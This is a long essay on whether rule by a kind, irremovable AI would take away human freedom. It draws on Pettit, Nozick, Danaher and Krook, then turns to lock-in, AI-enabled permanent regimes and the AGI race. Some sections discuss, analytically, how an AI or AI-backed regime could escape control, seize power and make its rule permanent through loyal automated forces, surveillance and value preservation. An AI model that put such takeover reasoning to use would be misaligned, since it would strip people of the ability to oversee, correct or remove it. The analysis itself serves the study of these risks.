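On the first account, people are free to the extent that nobody interferes with their choices, so a ruler who left everyone alone would take no freedom away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* traces this idea to Thomas Hobbes, Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill. The second account, freedom as non-domination, comes from ancient Rome, and its leading modern defender is the Princeton philosopher Philip Pettit. Pettit told Persuasion that to the Romans, being free meant not having a "boss".

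Philosophers often use the example of slaves whose master may whip them whenever he likes but nearly always leaves them alone. If freedom is non-interference, these slaves are largely free, and a slave becomes freer as he gets better at reading the master's moods and staying in his favor. Similarly, a colony that its empire hardly governed would become less free after independence if its own government passed more laws. Republicans, who define freedom as not being subject to another's arbitrary power, find these conclusions absurd. In 1769 the English writer Joseph Priestley argued that the lightly taxed American colonists lived in servitude, because the power that could take one penny from them could also take their last.

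Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, starts his account of domination with single choices. A person is dominated in a choice if another agent has the power to interfere in it more or less at will. Interfering means removing an option, replacing it (for example by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. An employee whose boss could fire them for their political opinions, but never does, speaks only with the boss's permission. Domination is most objectionable when it affects basic liberties, such as speaking, moving home and managing one's own affairs. Pettit thinks people have enough protection if they pass what he calls the eyeball test, meaning they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

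People can be dominated without knowing it, and the agent that dominates them does not have to be human. Pettit has states and other collective bodies in mind, but his definition of an agent also fits some machines. He defines an agent as a system that reliably pursues a goal as circumstances change, guided by its representations of those circumstances. A supreme AI would be an agent in this sense whether or not it was conscious. A score used in bail decisions would not be an agent because it pursues no goal.

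### An AI that grants every wish

An AI that nobody could remove might give people whatever they asked for, provided it hurt nobody else. It could not grant every wish, because some people would wish to remove it. So even on the first account of freedom, it would take away the option of changing the ruler. But it would also open up many new options by curing diseases and freeing people from unwanted work. Someone who cares only about non-interference could reasonably conclude that people had become freer than ever.

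People can get what they want without being free. IEET's *Freedom*, a discussion of Pettit's work, gives the example of a prisoner who learns to want whatever the warden wants. If having one's wishes satisfied were enough for freedom, the prisoner would be free while still locked in the cell. A very persuasive AI could likewise satisfy people by changing what they want, which might be easier than changing the world to suit them.

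On Pettit's account, the AI's subjects would be unfree even if it never influenced their wishes, because everything they enjoyed would depend on its permission. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry contrasts old books of advice for princes, which tried to make the master a better person, with republicans, who want to "render him less of a master". Similarly, some work on AI safety aims to give an AI good values, while other work aims to limit what it could do if its values were bad, for example by keeping courts and power stations under human control. A republican would want those limits even if the AI's values were good.

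Having power over someone does not always mean dominating them. In one of Pettit's examples, Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only at 24 hours' notice. Bob can refuse her tonight, but he does not dominate her, because he is following her instructions and she can get the key back tomorrow. Humanity could give an AI great powers on similar terms, with a year's notice instead of a day's, but the AI would not be supreme if people could enforce the notice.

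According to an old objection, which the entry traces to the English philosopher William Paley in 1785, non-domination is just another name for being safe from interference. If a human master has a 5 percent chance of turning cruel in any year, he has about a 64 percent chance of doing so within twenty years, so his slaves have good reason to fear him. But if an AI were certain never to turn cruel, its subjects would seem to have nothing to complain about.

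Pettit replies that people under a master can complain separately about the probability of harm, which falls as the master becomes more reliable, and about living under someone's power, which they do however unlikely the master is to use it. The disagreement is about whether the second complaint matters by itself. People can test their view by asking whether they would still want the right to dismiss an AI if they were certain it was kind. In practice nobody could be certain, so both sides have reason to want checks on the AI, but they would disagree about how much prosperity to give up for those checks once the AI seemed very safe.

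The philosopher Niko Kolodny, whom Pettit's paper answers, objects to a different evil, subordination, which means ranking below another person. Kolodny thinks only individual human beings can rank above anyone, and that it is a category mistake to call a person inferior to a collective body such as the state. If this is also true of machines, an AI that ruled everyone equally would subordinate nobody, and it might even abolish the ranks that people now hold over one another. But Kolodny accepts that being subject to an alien power may also be objectionable, so his theory does not rule out every objection to a supreme AI.

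### At which step would the subjects stop being ruled?

A supreme AI might consult its subjects constantly, as a considerate master might. *The Tale of the Slave* (Nozick, 1974) offers a way to judge how much difference this would make. The philosopher Robert Nozick asks readers to imagine being a slave whose condition improves in nine stages. The first master is brutal, and the next beats slaves only for breaking rules. Later masters share things out fairly, then require only three days' work a week, and then let slaves work in the city if they send back three-sevenths of their wages. In the sixth stage, the master's 10,000 other slaves decide everything by vote, including what the slave may do and how much of the slave's earnings to take. The slave then gains the right to join the discussion, then a vote that counts only in a tie, and finally an ordinary vote. Nozick asks which of these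 changes made it no longer the tale of a slave.

Nozick's book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* defends a minimal state, and *A Heap of Slavery* takes the tale's intended answer to be that none of the changes ended the slavery. It also argues that the tale is more than a sorites, the puzzle about removing grains from a heap. This seems right, because Nozick can point out that others decide what happens to the reader throughout. The vote the reader gets at the end changes very little, since it matters only when the other 10,000 tie. If they each voted by tossing a coin, they would tie about once in 125 votes. If each had a 52 percent chance of voting yes, they would tie only about once in 380,000.

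An AI version of the tale might have five stages:

1. The AI decides everything alone, and kindly.
2. It polls people before each decision and gives weight to their answers.
3. It promises to do what the majority wants, except about its own position.
4. It drops the exception and promises to give up power if voters ask it to.
5. People count the votes themselves and could force the AI to accept the result.

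By the definition of a supreme AI, its rule ends only at the fifth stage. The AI can learn what people want from a poll, and a promise gives them grounds to complain if the AI breaks it, but neither lets them overrule the AI. Nozick mentions a master who lets a slave decide any matter the master is indifferent to. Similarly, an AI might follow every poll for a century because it had no objection to the results. People would find out whether they controlled it only when they wanted something it opposed.

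Nozick was interested in whether the majority might have become the master instead after the fifth stage. He describes the 10,000 voters as a single master with 10,000 heads. Kolodny and the philosopher Thomas Simpson press a similar worry against Pettit, who replies that citizens who check a government are more like a team with a few fixed plans than like a ruler who can invent new ones. Drivers who follow the rules of the road can jointly avoid collisions, but this does not give them a plan for jointly attacking cyclists. Majorities have often found a procedure for singling people out, and Pettit's answer works only where the constitution gives them none.

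Pettit uses the same reasoning against La Boétie, who told a tyrant's subjects that they would be free as soon as they resolved to serve no more. People may jointly keep a despot in power without having a shared plan for stopping. So even an AI that depended on human work could dominate people if none of them could count on the others to refuse.

Citizens of a free country also lose votes and have to live with the results. Pettit tests whether their government dominates them by asking whether someone who loses, for example because the state builds a prison next to their house, has reason to think it was just tough luck and not ill will. The test assumes a system that citizens control together on equal terms, so a supreme AI would not pass it merely by being impartial, even if it were more impartial than any politician. The person living next to the prison could be sure that no malice was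 involved but would have had no share in controlling the decision.

### Good decisions that nobody can follow

Someone could reject Pettit's account of freedom and still doubt that an AI had the right to rule. Danaher (2016), in *The Threat of Algocracy*, argues that decisions can be good and yet illegitimate because people can neither understand them nor take part in making them. By "algocracy" John Danaher, a legal philosopher, does not mean that machines have seized power. He means government in which algorithms organise the information behind public decisions and so limit what people can do in the process. A public decision is legitimate if those who make it have the right to impose it by force. The argument has three steps:

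1. Legitimate procedures must allow people to take part in them and understand them.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms reduces people's ability to do either.
3. Therefore this reliance threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher illustrates the second step with Amazon's warehouses, where an algorithm assigns each product to any free shelf space, so unrelated goods sit side by side. Workers know the system is meant to be efficient but cannot find anything without its directions. Danaher fears that government could become like this, and thinks citizens would need to know more than a system's purpose. If an algorithm chose whose taxes to audit, they would need to be able to examine and challenge the factors it used.

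Human review might not solve the problem. If the system is too complex for anyone to follow, the reviewers can only approve its output. If a few experts can follow it, everyone else has to defer to them, which Danaher also considers a threat to legitimacy. If each citizen had a personal AI to explain the government's AI, citizens might just defer to their own AI instead. Danaher cites chess competitions between human-computer teams, in which top-ranked players could be a handicap because they overruled the computer too often.

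Modern states are already opaque. Nobody understands a whole tax code, and most voters could not explain how their central bank sets interest rates. Danaher grants this but calls it a compromise that people should escape if they can. Still, someone can explain each clause of a tax code, and a citizen who distrusts the government's lawyers can hire others. If no group of people could understand an AI's policies, people would have no independent way to check the AI's account of them, even if that account were honest and very clear.

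The other common reply is that outcomes matter more than procedures. Danaher takes this seriously because algorithms can help short-staffed agencies catch tax evaders and might treat minorities more fairly than prejudiced officials do. A person who judges procedures only by their results could conclude that a wise AI had a better right to rule than any parliament. Danaher objects that this person might also have to approve of cruelty to witnesses if it made verdicts more accurate. This objection is weaker than it looks, because the witnesses' suffering is itself a bad result. Danaher himself values both results and procedures, so he does not recommend dismantling every system of algorithmic government. His later chapter *Freedom in an Age of Algocracy* argues that such government can be both "emancipatory and enslaving".

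Mikhail Volkov makes a more philosophical criticism in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025). He argues that opacity makes a government illegitimate only because it leads to violations of rulers' duties to the public. Algorithms do not seem to have duties of this kind, so standards designed for human rulers apply to them with less force, and critics of algorithmic rule need a new argument. They could appeal to non-domination, which concerns the power people live under rather than whether the ruler has failed in a duty. The people who installed the algorithm also have duties to the public, which they cannot escape by delegating decisions to it.

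### Humanity under a guardian

The arguments so far are about who holds power, but Joshua Krook, a researcher at the University of Antwerp, is more concerned with what happens to people who no longer make decisions. In *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025), he assumes an aligned, benevolent AI that is much smarter than people. People would let it choose their food, jobs and partners because it chose better. Eventually they would have to either decide for themselves and live worse, or live well under the AI's control.

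Krook compares this to a conservatorship, in which a court gives a guardian control over the affairs of someone it considers unable to manage them. The singer Britney Spears lived under one from 2008 to 2021. Her father controlled her money, her work and whether she could marry, while she continued to tour the world. In June 2021 she told the judge, "I just want my life back." Krook thinks an AI could put all humans in this position for their own good.

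The comparison is too mild in one respect, since a judge could end the conservatorship but no court could overrule a supreme AI. It may also be too harsh, because some of what people find disturbing about such cases may come from the danger that a human guardian will profit from the arrangement or misjudge the person in his care. A truly aligned AI would not exploit anyone. Someone else would still be running a competent adult's life, and readers will differ about how bad that is when it is done well.

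Self-driving cars show how such control could grow out of a sensible concern for safety. According to insurance data that Krook cites, Waymo's cars led to 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. People could therefore reasonably let a car do the driving. But a car programmed to prevent all harm might refuse to take its owner to a best friend's birthday party on a rainy night. It would then be going beyond driving and making a decision about its owner's life, namely whether the party was worth the risk.

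Krook argues that nothing can compensate for the loss of autonomy, and uses the example of the "happy slave" in American pro-slavery writing. Defenders of slavery claimed that slaves were happy, and Northerners often remarked on how happy they looked as they sang in the fields. But Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, wrote that slaves sang most when they were unhappy. His account is a good reason to distrust a ruler's reports of how happy the ruled are, but it does not establish Krook's stronger claim that people without freedom can never be truly happy. The case against slavery does not depend on that claim, since slavery would have been wrong even if some slaves had been content.

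Krook also says that deciding for oneself would become illogical once an AI decided better. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that no reward makes up for lost autonomy. If autonomy is worth that much, it is rational to keep it and accept worse results. Isaiah Berlin, in a passage that Isocracy Network reproduces, described the wish behind such a choice as the wish to be "a doer—deciding, not being decided for". A person may want to choose their own career or spouse, even knowing that an expert would choose better, because a life that someone else has arranged seems less like their own.

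Deciding is also a skill that people can lose. Krook cites a survey by Microsoft researchers of 319 people who used generative AI at work. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking. The survey relied on self-reports and cannot show that AI caused the difference, but it is plausible that relying on AI weakens the skill. A benevolent AI could try to prevent this by leaving people some decisions, including ones they would get wrong, as good parents do. People would then keep the skill but use it only with the AI's permission. And unlike children, whose parents expect them to outgrow supervision, humanity might always need a much more intelligent guardian.

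### The case for accepting a kind ruler

Many people have no political freedom to lose. Billions live under governments they cannot vote out, and many others depend on employers or foreign powers they cannot influence. For someone living under a brutal dictator, rule by a benevolent AI would greatly reduce interference and might not increase domination at all. Republican theorists can agree that this person's life would improve. But dictators grow old and need soldiers who will obey them, so their subjects have some hope of change, which the subjects of a supreme AI might not have.

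Kolodny thinks that on Pettit's theory everyone is always dominated, because almost any large group could gang up on one person. If he were right, people would be dominated with or without a supreme AI. Pettit replies that a group that might form does not yet have power over anyone. For example, the hostile customers of a café dominate a newcomer only if each knows that the others would join in the abuse. This reply is convincing, and it counts heavily against a supreme AI, which would already exist and would know what it could do.

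The appeal to welfare is harder to answer. Millions of young children die every year, mostly from causes that medicine can prevent or treat. If AI rule would save them, people who refused it to keep their vote would be letting those children die for the sake of their own independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry accepts that republican freedom is one good among others and may conflict with them. It also describes an imaginary community that regulates life in minute detail through strict, well-known rules. No one there is at the mercy of another's whim, but most people would not want to live there, and many might prefer an all-powerful AI that left them alone.

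The best answer to the appeal to welfare is that people may be able to get AI's benefits without being ruled by it. An AI can design vaccines and plan their distribution without holding final authority, as Amodei's distinction between governing and doing tasks implies. The argument for AI rule therefore has to rest on the extra good that an AI could do only if nobody could overrule it, which might include stopping wars that governments would otherwise fight. That benefit could be very large, but it is much smaller than everything AI could do for people.

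Some people reject the assumption that humans should stay in charge. On a cosmopolitan view, sophisticated AI systems could be persons whose interests matter as much as human ones, and loyalty to one's own species is a poor reason to deny them a share of the future. Parents expect their children to inherit the world. Eighteenth-century aristocrats might have tried to stop the industrial revolution to keep their rank, but many gained from it personally, and few people now regret that their class lost its dominance. Later generations might find a peaceful loss of human dominance just as acceptable.

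This argument depends on AI systems having lives that matter morally, which nobody has established. Even if they do, the comparison with aristocrats supports sharing power more than surrendering it. Aristocrats who lost their privileges and became ordinary citizens could still vote, go to court and stand for office. Under a supreme AI, people would lose the ability to overrule their rulers, so they would be more like the peasants those aristocrats once governed. A cosmopolitan could consistently welcome humans and AI systems governing together and oppose either dominating the other.

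### When prosperity under AI rule is a catastrophe

People who accept Pettit's account should call rule by even the kindest supreme AI subjugation, while those who care only about interference could call it good government. Neither view settles whether such rule would be an existential catastrophe, which requires a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The table covers AI rule that is permanent and under which everyone prospers.

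| Ethical view | Is it an existential catastrophe? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Only happiness matters | No, if people are about as happy as they could ever be | A different future would contain far more happiness |
| Getting what one wants matters | No, if the wishes are people's own | The AI shaped those wishes, or many people want self-rule |
| Self-rule is one good among several | It is a real loss, but not necessarily a drastic one | Self-rule makes up a large part of a good human life |
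| Nothing can compensate for lost autonomy | Yes | The AI leaves people in real control of their own lives |
| No one may subject others to domination, whatever the benefits | Creating such a ruler is wrong, but the result need not be a catastrophe | Domination also destroys much of what gives life value |
| AI systems matter as much as people do | No, if both humans and AI systems flourish | AI systems feel nothing, or treat people as inferiors |

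The view that self-rule is one good among several is probably the most common, but it leads to the least definite answer. People who hold it have to decide how much of humanity's potential consists in governing itself. Most of that potential could survive under a kind AI if a civilization's main achievements are its art, knowledge and friendships, but much more would be lost if those achievements are valuable partly because people chose and directed them.

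The assumption that the AI's rule would be permanent also matters a great deal. Most people in history lived under kings, masters or husbands they could not check, but few would call this an existential catastrophe, because their descendants could change those arrangements. A republican could likewise deny that a century under a benevolent AI would be an existential catastrophe, provided people could still end its rule afterwards.

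## When AI rule could no longer be undone

Lock-in is a state of affairs that has become practically impossible to reverse, so people could end AI rule only before it was locked in. Power, values, beliefs and dependence can each become locked in. Nobody can remove a ruler whose power is locked in, while a society whose values are locked in can no longer change the aims that guide it, whoever is in charge. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that locked-in values could end moral progress, because AI systems might preserve the defects in today's values long into the future. An AI built in 1750 to enforce the laws of the time permanently would still be returning runaway slaves to their owners today. Sahoo expects the same problem over a shorter period, with systems in 2050 still pursuing values that their designers chose in 2026.

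Lock-in of beliefs means that a mistaken view is so well established that contrary evidence no longer changes people's minds. Lock-in of dependence means that people cannot manage without a system, even if they have the right to switch it off. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, distinguishes lock-in from path dependency, in which an earlier choice only makes the alternatives more expensive. AI needs vast physical infrastructure and long supply chains, which are costly to change once built.

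One kind of lock-in can exist without the others. An AI that nobody could remove might still adjust its policies to each generation's opinions, so power would be locked in but values would not. One kind can also lead to another. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that a leader whose automated armies and bureaucracies stayed loyal could keep the same values in force.

The best-known study of the subject is Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), which Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman wrote in 2022. They define a feature of the world as locked in when the uncertainty about its long-run form has shrunk greatly. They avoid defining lock-in by what anyone is able to change, because a ruler might be able to change a policy but never want to. For people under AI rule, however, it matters most whether they can end that rule themselves. If they cannot, their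 subjection is locked in, even if the AI could still give up power.

### Why past regimes ended

Many rulers have wanted their regimes to last forever, but none has succeeded. The table lists four reasons they failed and how AI might address each one.

| What ended or changed regimes | Past example | How AI could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Death and succession | Soviet and Chinese communism changed course under new leaders | An AI does not age, and its owners can copy it |
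| Revolt | Soldiers joined a coup or let it happen | Automated soldiers and police would stay loyal |
| Outside rivals | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lost a war after 12 years | A world government would have no foreign enemies |
| Drift in values | The printing press helped Protestantism to spread | A stored copy of the original AI could correct its successors |

Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI, which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person, would make it feasible to remove all four. An institution could then pursue almost any fixed goal for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. They argue that this is feasible, not that it is likely, and they assume the institution already has uncontested military and economic power.

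Removing death as a limit on a ruler's time in power might matter least. An analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg found that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer, so most dictators evidently lose power for other reasons.

Revolts have usually succeeded because the regime's own supporters joined them or stood aside. AI systems that shared the ruler's goal would do neither, and they could watch everyone else. In 2022, renting chips with roughly the processing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, having an AI watch one person around the clock would cost $87,600 a year. Watching eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the world's annual output. If the price fell a hundredfold, the total would be $7 trillion, which a wealthy world government could afford. That government might not need to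 watch people so closely, since it would mainly have to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction or founding a rival power.

A regime that could design its subjects might not need surveillance. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that most future beings will probably be AI systems whose preferences someone has chosen. A dictator could then rule a population that sincerely approved of the dictatorship.

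Value drift is the hardest of the internal causes to rule out, because an AI has to learn about a changing world and what it learns could alter its aims. Storing the original aims is fairly easy. Error correction, which adds spare information so that a computer can detect and repair damaged data, could preserve them almost perfectly, and copies on several continents would protect them from any local disaster. To deal with drift, Finnveden and colleagues suggest restarting an untouched copy of the original AI to judge each difficult case, which MacAskill compares to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

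The institution could also consult several copies and follow the majority. If each copy had an independent 1 percent chance of judging wrongly, a majority of three would be wrong about once in 3,400 cases, and a majority of nine about once in 80 million. This protection fails if the copies go wrong for the same reason. For example, nine copies that read the same persuasive argument might all change their minds. Finnveden and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out every source of drift, and they are less certain of this part of their case. A ruler who feared drift enough could forbid philosophy or halt technological progress, which would make the regime more stable but life under it worse.

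Their argument is about institutions that use aligned AI, and they do not examine what would happen after a takeover. A misaligned AI that had seized power would have its own alignment problem, because it would need helpers and successors that kept its aims. It might solve that problem more easily than people could, but it could still fail.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that an immortal AI would lock in its values. His *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, observes that firms, cities and nations are roughly immortal, but their values often change greatly. Software doesn't die either, but it decays. The comparison with firms is imperfect because an AI could be restored from a saved copy, unlike a firm's founder. Hanson's point that immortal rulers can still have rivals is stronger.

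Holden Karnofsky, a writer on the long-term effects of AI, agrees that technology is less likely to remove competition between societies than any other cause of change. *Weak point in “most important century”* (2021) describes three ways this competition might still end. The first country to automate research could gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead within months. The great powers could divide up territory under an enforceable agreement. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that nobody could conquer anyone. All three are guesses about technology that does not exist, so permanent AI rule over the whole world is much less certain than AI rule that lasts longer than any human dictatorship.

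A regime would not need all these techniques at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government that can secure its power for only ten years, but uses that time to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the regime has a 10 percent chance of falling in each period, it has only a 59 percent chance of surviving the first five, or 310 years in total, and will almost certainly fall eventually. But if the chance starts at 10 percent and halves with each period, the regime has about an 81 percent chance of lasting forever. People could therefore pass the point of no return while the regime still looked fragile and the technology for permanent rule did not yet exist.

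### When people learn from a machine that learns from them

Beliefs could become locked in without any ruler intending it. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) study a feedback loop between chatbots and their users. A user tells a chatbot an opinion, and its developers train the next version on conversations like that one. The new version repeats the opinion to the same user, who mistakes it for independent confirmation and grows more confident by counting the same evidence twice. The following version is then trained on that increased confidence.

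In the mathematical model, everyone in a group tries to estimate the same unknown number, such as the length of a road. At each step they take a new measurement, which contains some random error, and hear the estimates of others they trust. They combine these, giving more weight to estimates held with more confidence. A grid of numbers called the trust matrix, **W**, records how much each member trusts each other member. An entry of 0 means that one member ignores another, 1 means taking the other's stated confidence at face value, and 0.1 means dividing it by ten. Everyone's confidence then changes according to the rule

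new confidence = confidence from one's own measurements + **W** × old confidence.

The outcome depends on the spectral radius of **W**, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues. This is roughly the factor by which confidence grows at each step just from people passing it around the group. If it is below 1, the influence of old opinions fades and the measurements outweigh them. If it is above 1, that influence grows exponentially, while the confidence people get from their measurements grows only in proportion to time, so the earliest opinions outweigh all later evidence.

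Suppose that the group consists of one AI and *N* − 1 people who talk only to the AI. If the AI trusts each person to the degree λ₁ and each person trusts the AI to the degree λ₂, the spectral radius is √((*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂). It exceeds 1 when

(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1.

If *N* is 101, there are 100 people. Suppose each starts with one unit of confidence and every trust level is 0.2. The AI receives 100 × 0.2 = 20 units, and each person gets back 20 × 0.2 = 4. One trip around the loop has quadrupled each person's confidence without any new evidence. If the trust levels are 0.1, each person gets back one unit, and if they are 0.05, only a quarter of a unit. So in this example, lock-in requires only that people and the AI trust each other at a level slightly above 0.1.

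The theorem proves that when the spectral radius exceeds 1, at least one member's combined estimate has zero probability of settling on the truth. With one AI and its users, this applies to everybody. When the radius is below 1, everyone is certain to reach the truth eventually. The theorem does not prove that the locked-in belief will be badly wrong. If 100 people each measure a road with a typical error of ten metres, the average of their first measurements will typically be off by about one metre. Even if they became completely certain of that average, it would be accurate enough for a good map.

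Qiu and colleagues call lock-in inevitable under these conditions, but one condition is that people never realize the AI is repeating their own opinions. Another is that trust stays high as the group grows, and they acknowledge that people tend to give each member of a large group less weight. Suppose the AI divides a total trust of 1 equally among its users, so that each of 100 users gets 0.01. The formula then reduces to λ₂ > 1, which means lock-in would require people to trust the AI more than themselves. The same would be true with a million users.

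They also ran simulations in which a small language model played 100 people and an authority they consulted. The topics came from a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds, and included whether population decline is good for the young. The authority's only information was what the simulated people believed. On all four topics, opinions converged at about 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, the instructions forbade the simulated people to call an issue complex and required them to take an unambiguous stance. This could have produced much of the extremism, though it doesn't so easily explain why they agreed. The simulated people also never encountered new evidence, which real people would have to ignore for a false belief to stay locked in.

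To study real users, the team analysed 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of ChatGPT over a year. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in the users' messages. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of the cheaper GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downward each of the three times the site adopted a newer version. Among the heaviest users, variety was lower after updates on all six measures, but only two of these results were statistically significant.

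Qiu and colleagues regard this as early evidence because they could not rule out every other cause. People might have started using the chatbot for a narrower range of tasks without changing their beliefs. A year of messages also cannot show whether a belief has become hard to change. They also name forces that work against the loop, including human fact-checking and abilities that AI acquires without learning from people. A model that learns mathematics from proofs a computer can check is not just repeating its users' opinions. Nobody knows how strong these forces are compared with the loop.

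AI rule could become permanent, even if people kept every means of ending it, if their beliefs became locked in. For example, people who were certain that they could not govern themselves would never vote to try.

### Little influence now and little chance of regaining it

An example with invented figures shows why Sienicki and Sienicki separate people's present influence (*H*) from the chance that people will not lose it permanently (*Q*).

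Imagine two countries, Northland and Southland. Northland's voters have approved a five-year experiment in which an AI decides nearly all public spending, so *H* is 0.2. But the treasury has kept its trained staff and its own records, and the AI's powers will lapse unless parliament renews them, so *Q* is 0.95. In Southland, ministers still make most decisions, so *H* is 0.8. But its treasury stopped training economists years ago, and only the AI can read the accounts. Within a decade nobody will be able to prepare a budget without it, so *Q* is 0.5. Southland is in much more danger, although an observer who measured only present influence would worry about Northland.

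The difference also affects what people notice. If an AI took over half of ministers' decisions in one year, newspapers would report it. When Southland closed its last training course for treasury economists, *Q* fell but *H* stayed the same, because the existing staff still worked there.

Neither number shows that a loss is permanent. *Q* is a forecast, and even if it is only 0.1, people will avoid permanent loss in one case out of ten. Two centuries without recovery would not prove permanence either, because people might still recover later.

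### Whether anything is truly permanent

Someone might object that nothing lasts forever. Every empire has fallen, and the Sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable. Hanson thinks even a regime that controlled the whole Earth would have to compete with alien civilizations in roughly a billion years.

The record of fallen empires is weaker evidence than it seems, because all past rulers were mortal and needed human soldiers. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always stops with the ball in one slot. The objection about the Sun and the aliens is correct but makes little difference, since a loss that lasts for nearly all of humanity's future is nearly as bad as one that lasts for all of it. MacAskill therefore asks whether an effect is "persistent", meaning it lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilization's lifetime. *Here Are The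 Pathways*, an essay on how lock-in might happen, sets a lower standard of centuries or millennia.

Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* measures the value of humanity's future as the area under a curve of how good each moment is. This measure can be used to compare a long loss with a permanent one. If civilization would otherwise last a million equally good years, and AI rule makes each year half as good, permanent rule would destroy 50 percent of the future's value. Rule for 100,000 years would destroy 5 percent, and rule for a century 0.005 percent. On these assumptions, a loss would have to last 900,000 years to be nine-tenths as bad as a permanent one, or 900 years if civilization would last only a thousand.

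People who care less about the distant future will consider a much shorter period of AI rule nearly as bad as permanent rule. If each year counts 1 percent less than the year before, a century of AI rule is about 63 percent as bad as permanent rule, and three centuries are about 95 percent as bad. Even eighty years of AI rule could span some people's entire lives.

A temporary regime can also do permanent damage. If an AI ruled for a century and then stepped down, but had already decided which people would settle other planets and under what laws, the harm would last long after its rule ended. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, examines whether existential catastrophe should be defined as a loss of humanity's potential or a loss of expected value, the average value of possible futures weighted by their probabilities. Suppose that an AI regime leaves people a 10 percent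 chance of ever recovering. Their potential survives, because a good future is still possible, but most of the expected value is already lost. People who use the second definition could call this a catastrophe on the first day, before knowing whether the regime will last.

### How to tell whether a delegation is still reversible

People can check whether they could take a particular job back from an AI, even though they cannot observe *Q* directly. One sign is that enough staff can still do the work. Suppose that a pensions agency needs 120 trained people to assess claims by hand and has 200 when it introduces an AI. If 8 percent of them leave each year and the agency trains nobody new, it will fall below 120 after about six years. The agency can predict this date and start training replacements well before then. It should also test its current staff, because someone who has only approved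 the AI's decisions for five years may no longer be able to assess a claim.

Another sign that an agency could still stop using the AI is a fallback it has tested. An untested manual system may depend on a database that only the AI can search. The agency could pay one region's pensions without the AI for a week each year and count the mistakes. It also needs to compare how long the fallback can run with how long a permanent replacement would take to build. If staff can keep payments going for 30 days but a new system would take 18 months, the agency cannot stop using the AI without interrupting payments.

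Somebody must also have the legal power to withdraw the AI's authority, and that power is safer if the authority expires automatically. *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (MacAskill, 2025) proposes that a convention drafting rules for a world with advanced AI could adopt a constitution for only one year and then renegotiate it. A reader, Jacob Watts, replied that the world could still slide into lock-in if each constitution lasted longer than the one before. It is therefore useful to check whether the periods between renewals are getting longer and whether anyone has ever refused to renew.

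Finally, the expense and disruption of leaving an AI system have to be small enough that people would accept them. The Dutch government could obey the court that stopped SyRI partly because it had other ways to look for fraud. After a scandal, a government might accept spending 5 percent of a pensions agency's annual budget to leave an AI system, but almost no government would accept six months without pensions, even if the law allowed it to leave. The agency should estimate the expense and disruption every year so that it can notice a steady rise while leaving is still acceptable.

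An agency needs all four, since a legal right to withdraw is useless without people who can do the work, and trained people cannot help if the law forbids them to step in. Staff should do the practice runs without the AI's help. If it prepares the files and writes the instructions for replacing it, they will learn only that they can manage when it cooperates.

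## Whether people can still choose otherwise

A pensions agency would gain little from being able to take its work back from an AI if someone else built a supreme AI. One of the main premises behind the inevitability claim is that someone will build one whatever others do. If so, the outcome is inevitable only in the sense that no single actor can prevent it.

### The case that nobody can stop

*The Competitive Engines of AGI-Induced Extinction*, a chapter from a book on superintelligence, argues with hardly any qualifications that the race to build AGI will continue even if most people know it is dangerous. It claims that a company that follows strict safety rules will lose to a rival that drops them, and that if either the United States or China slows down, the other will speed up. In its view, a treaty would not help because governments would carry on in secret laboratories, and even independent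 groups will be able to build AGI as computing gets cheaper.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the military version of this argument the dominance doctrine. Its supporters expect AI systems to take over AI research, after which even a small lead could keep growing until it was overwhelming. The leading country might disable its enemies' nuclear forces with cyberattacks, or shoot down every missile they launched, and so defeat them with few losses of its own. President Trump seems to agree about the stakes. In September 2026 he said that superintelligence would have a winner and a loser, and probably no second place, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

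The argument gets stronger as the number of possible builders grows. If ten organisations each had an independent 20 percent chance of building a dangerous AI, the chance that at least one would do so is about 89 percent (1 − 0.8¹⁰). But their chances would not be independent if one law or treaty covered them all. There may also be far fewer than ten. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the blogger Alberto considers two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominant at the frontier. *The Competitive Engines of AGI-Induced Extinction* accepts that development still takes enormous resources.

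The chapter predicts that a superintelligent AI will almost certainly escape its builders' control, whoever they are. This prediction also weakens its case that the race to build one is unstoppable. Amadori and colleagues point out that the dominance doctrine assumes the winner keeps control of the AI. A government that believed the chapter would see no dominance to gain by winning, so the race depends partly on governments not believing it.

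### A race between two players

In a simple game, two countries, A and B, each decide whether to race toward superintelligence or pause. The value of racing while the other pauses, *w*, depends on whether the racer keeps control of what it builds.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | Each gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets *w* |
| **A races** | A gets *w*, B gets 0 | Each gets 1 |

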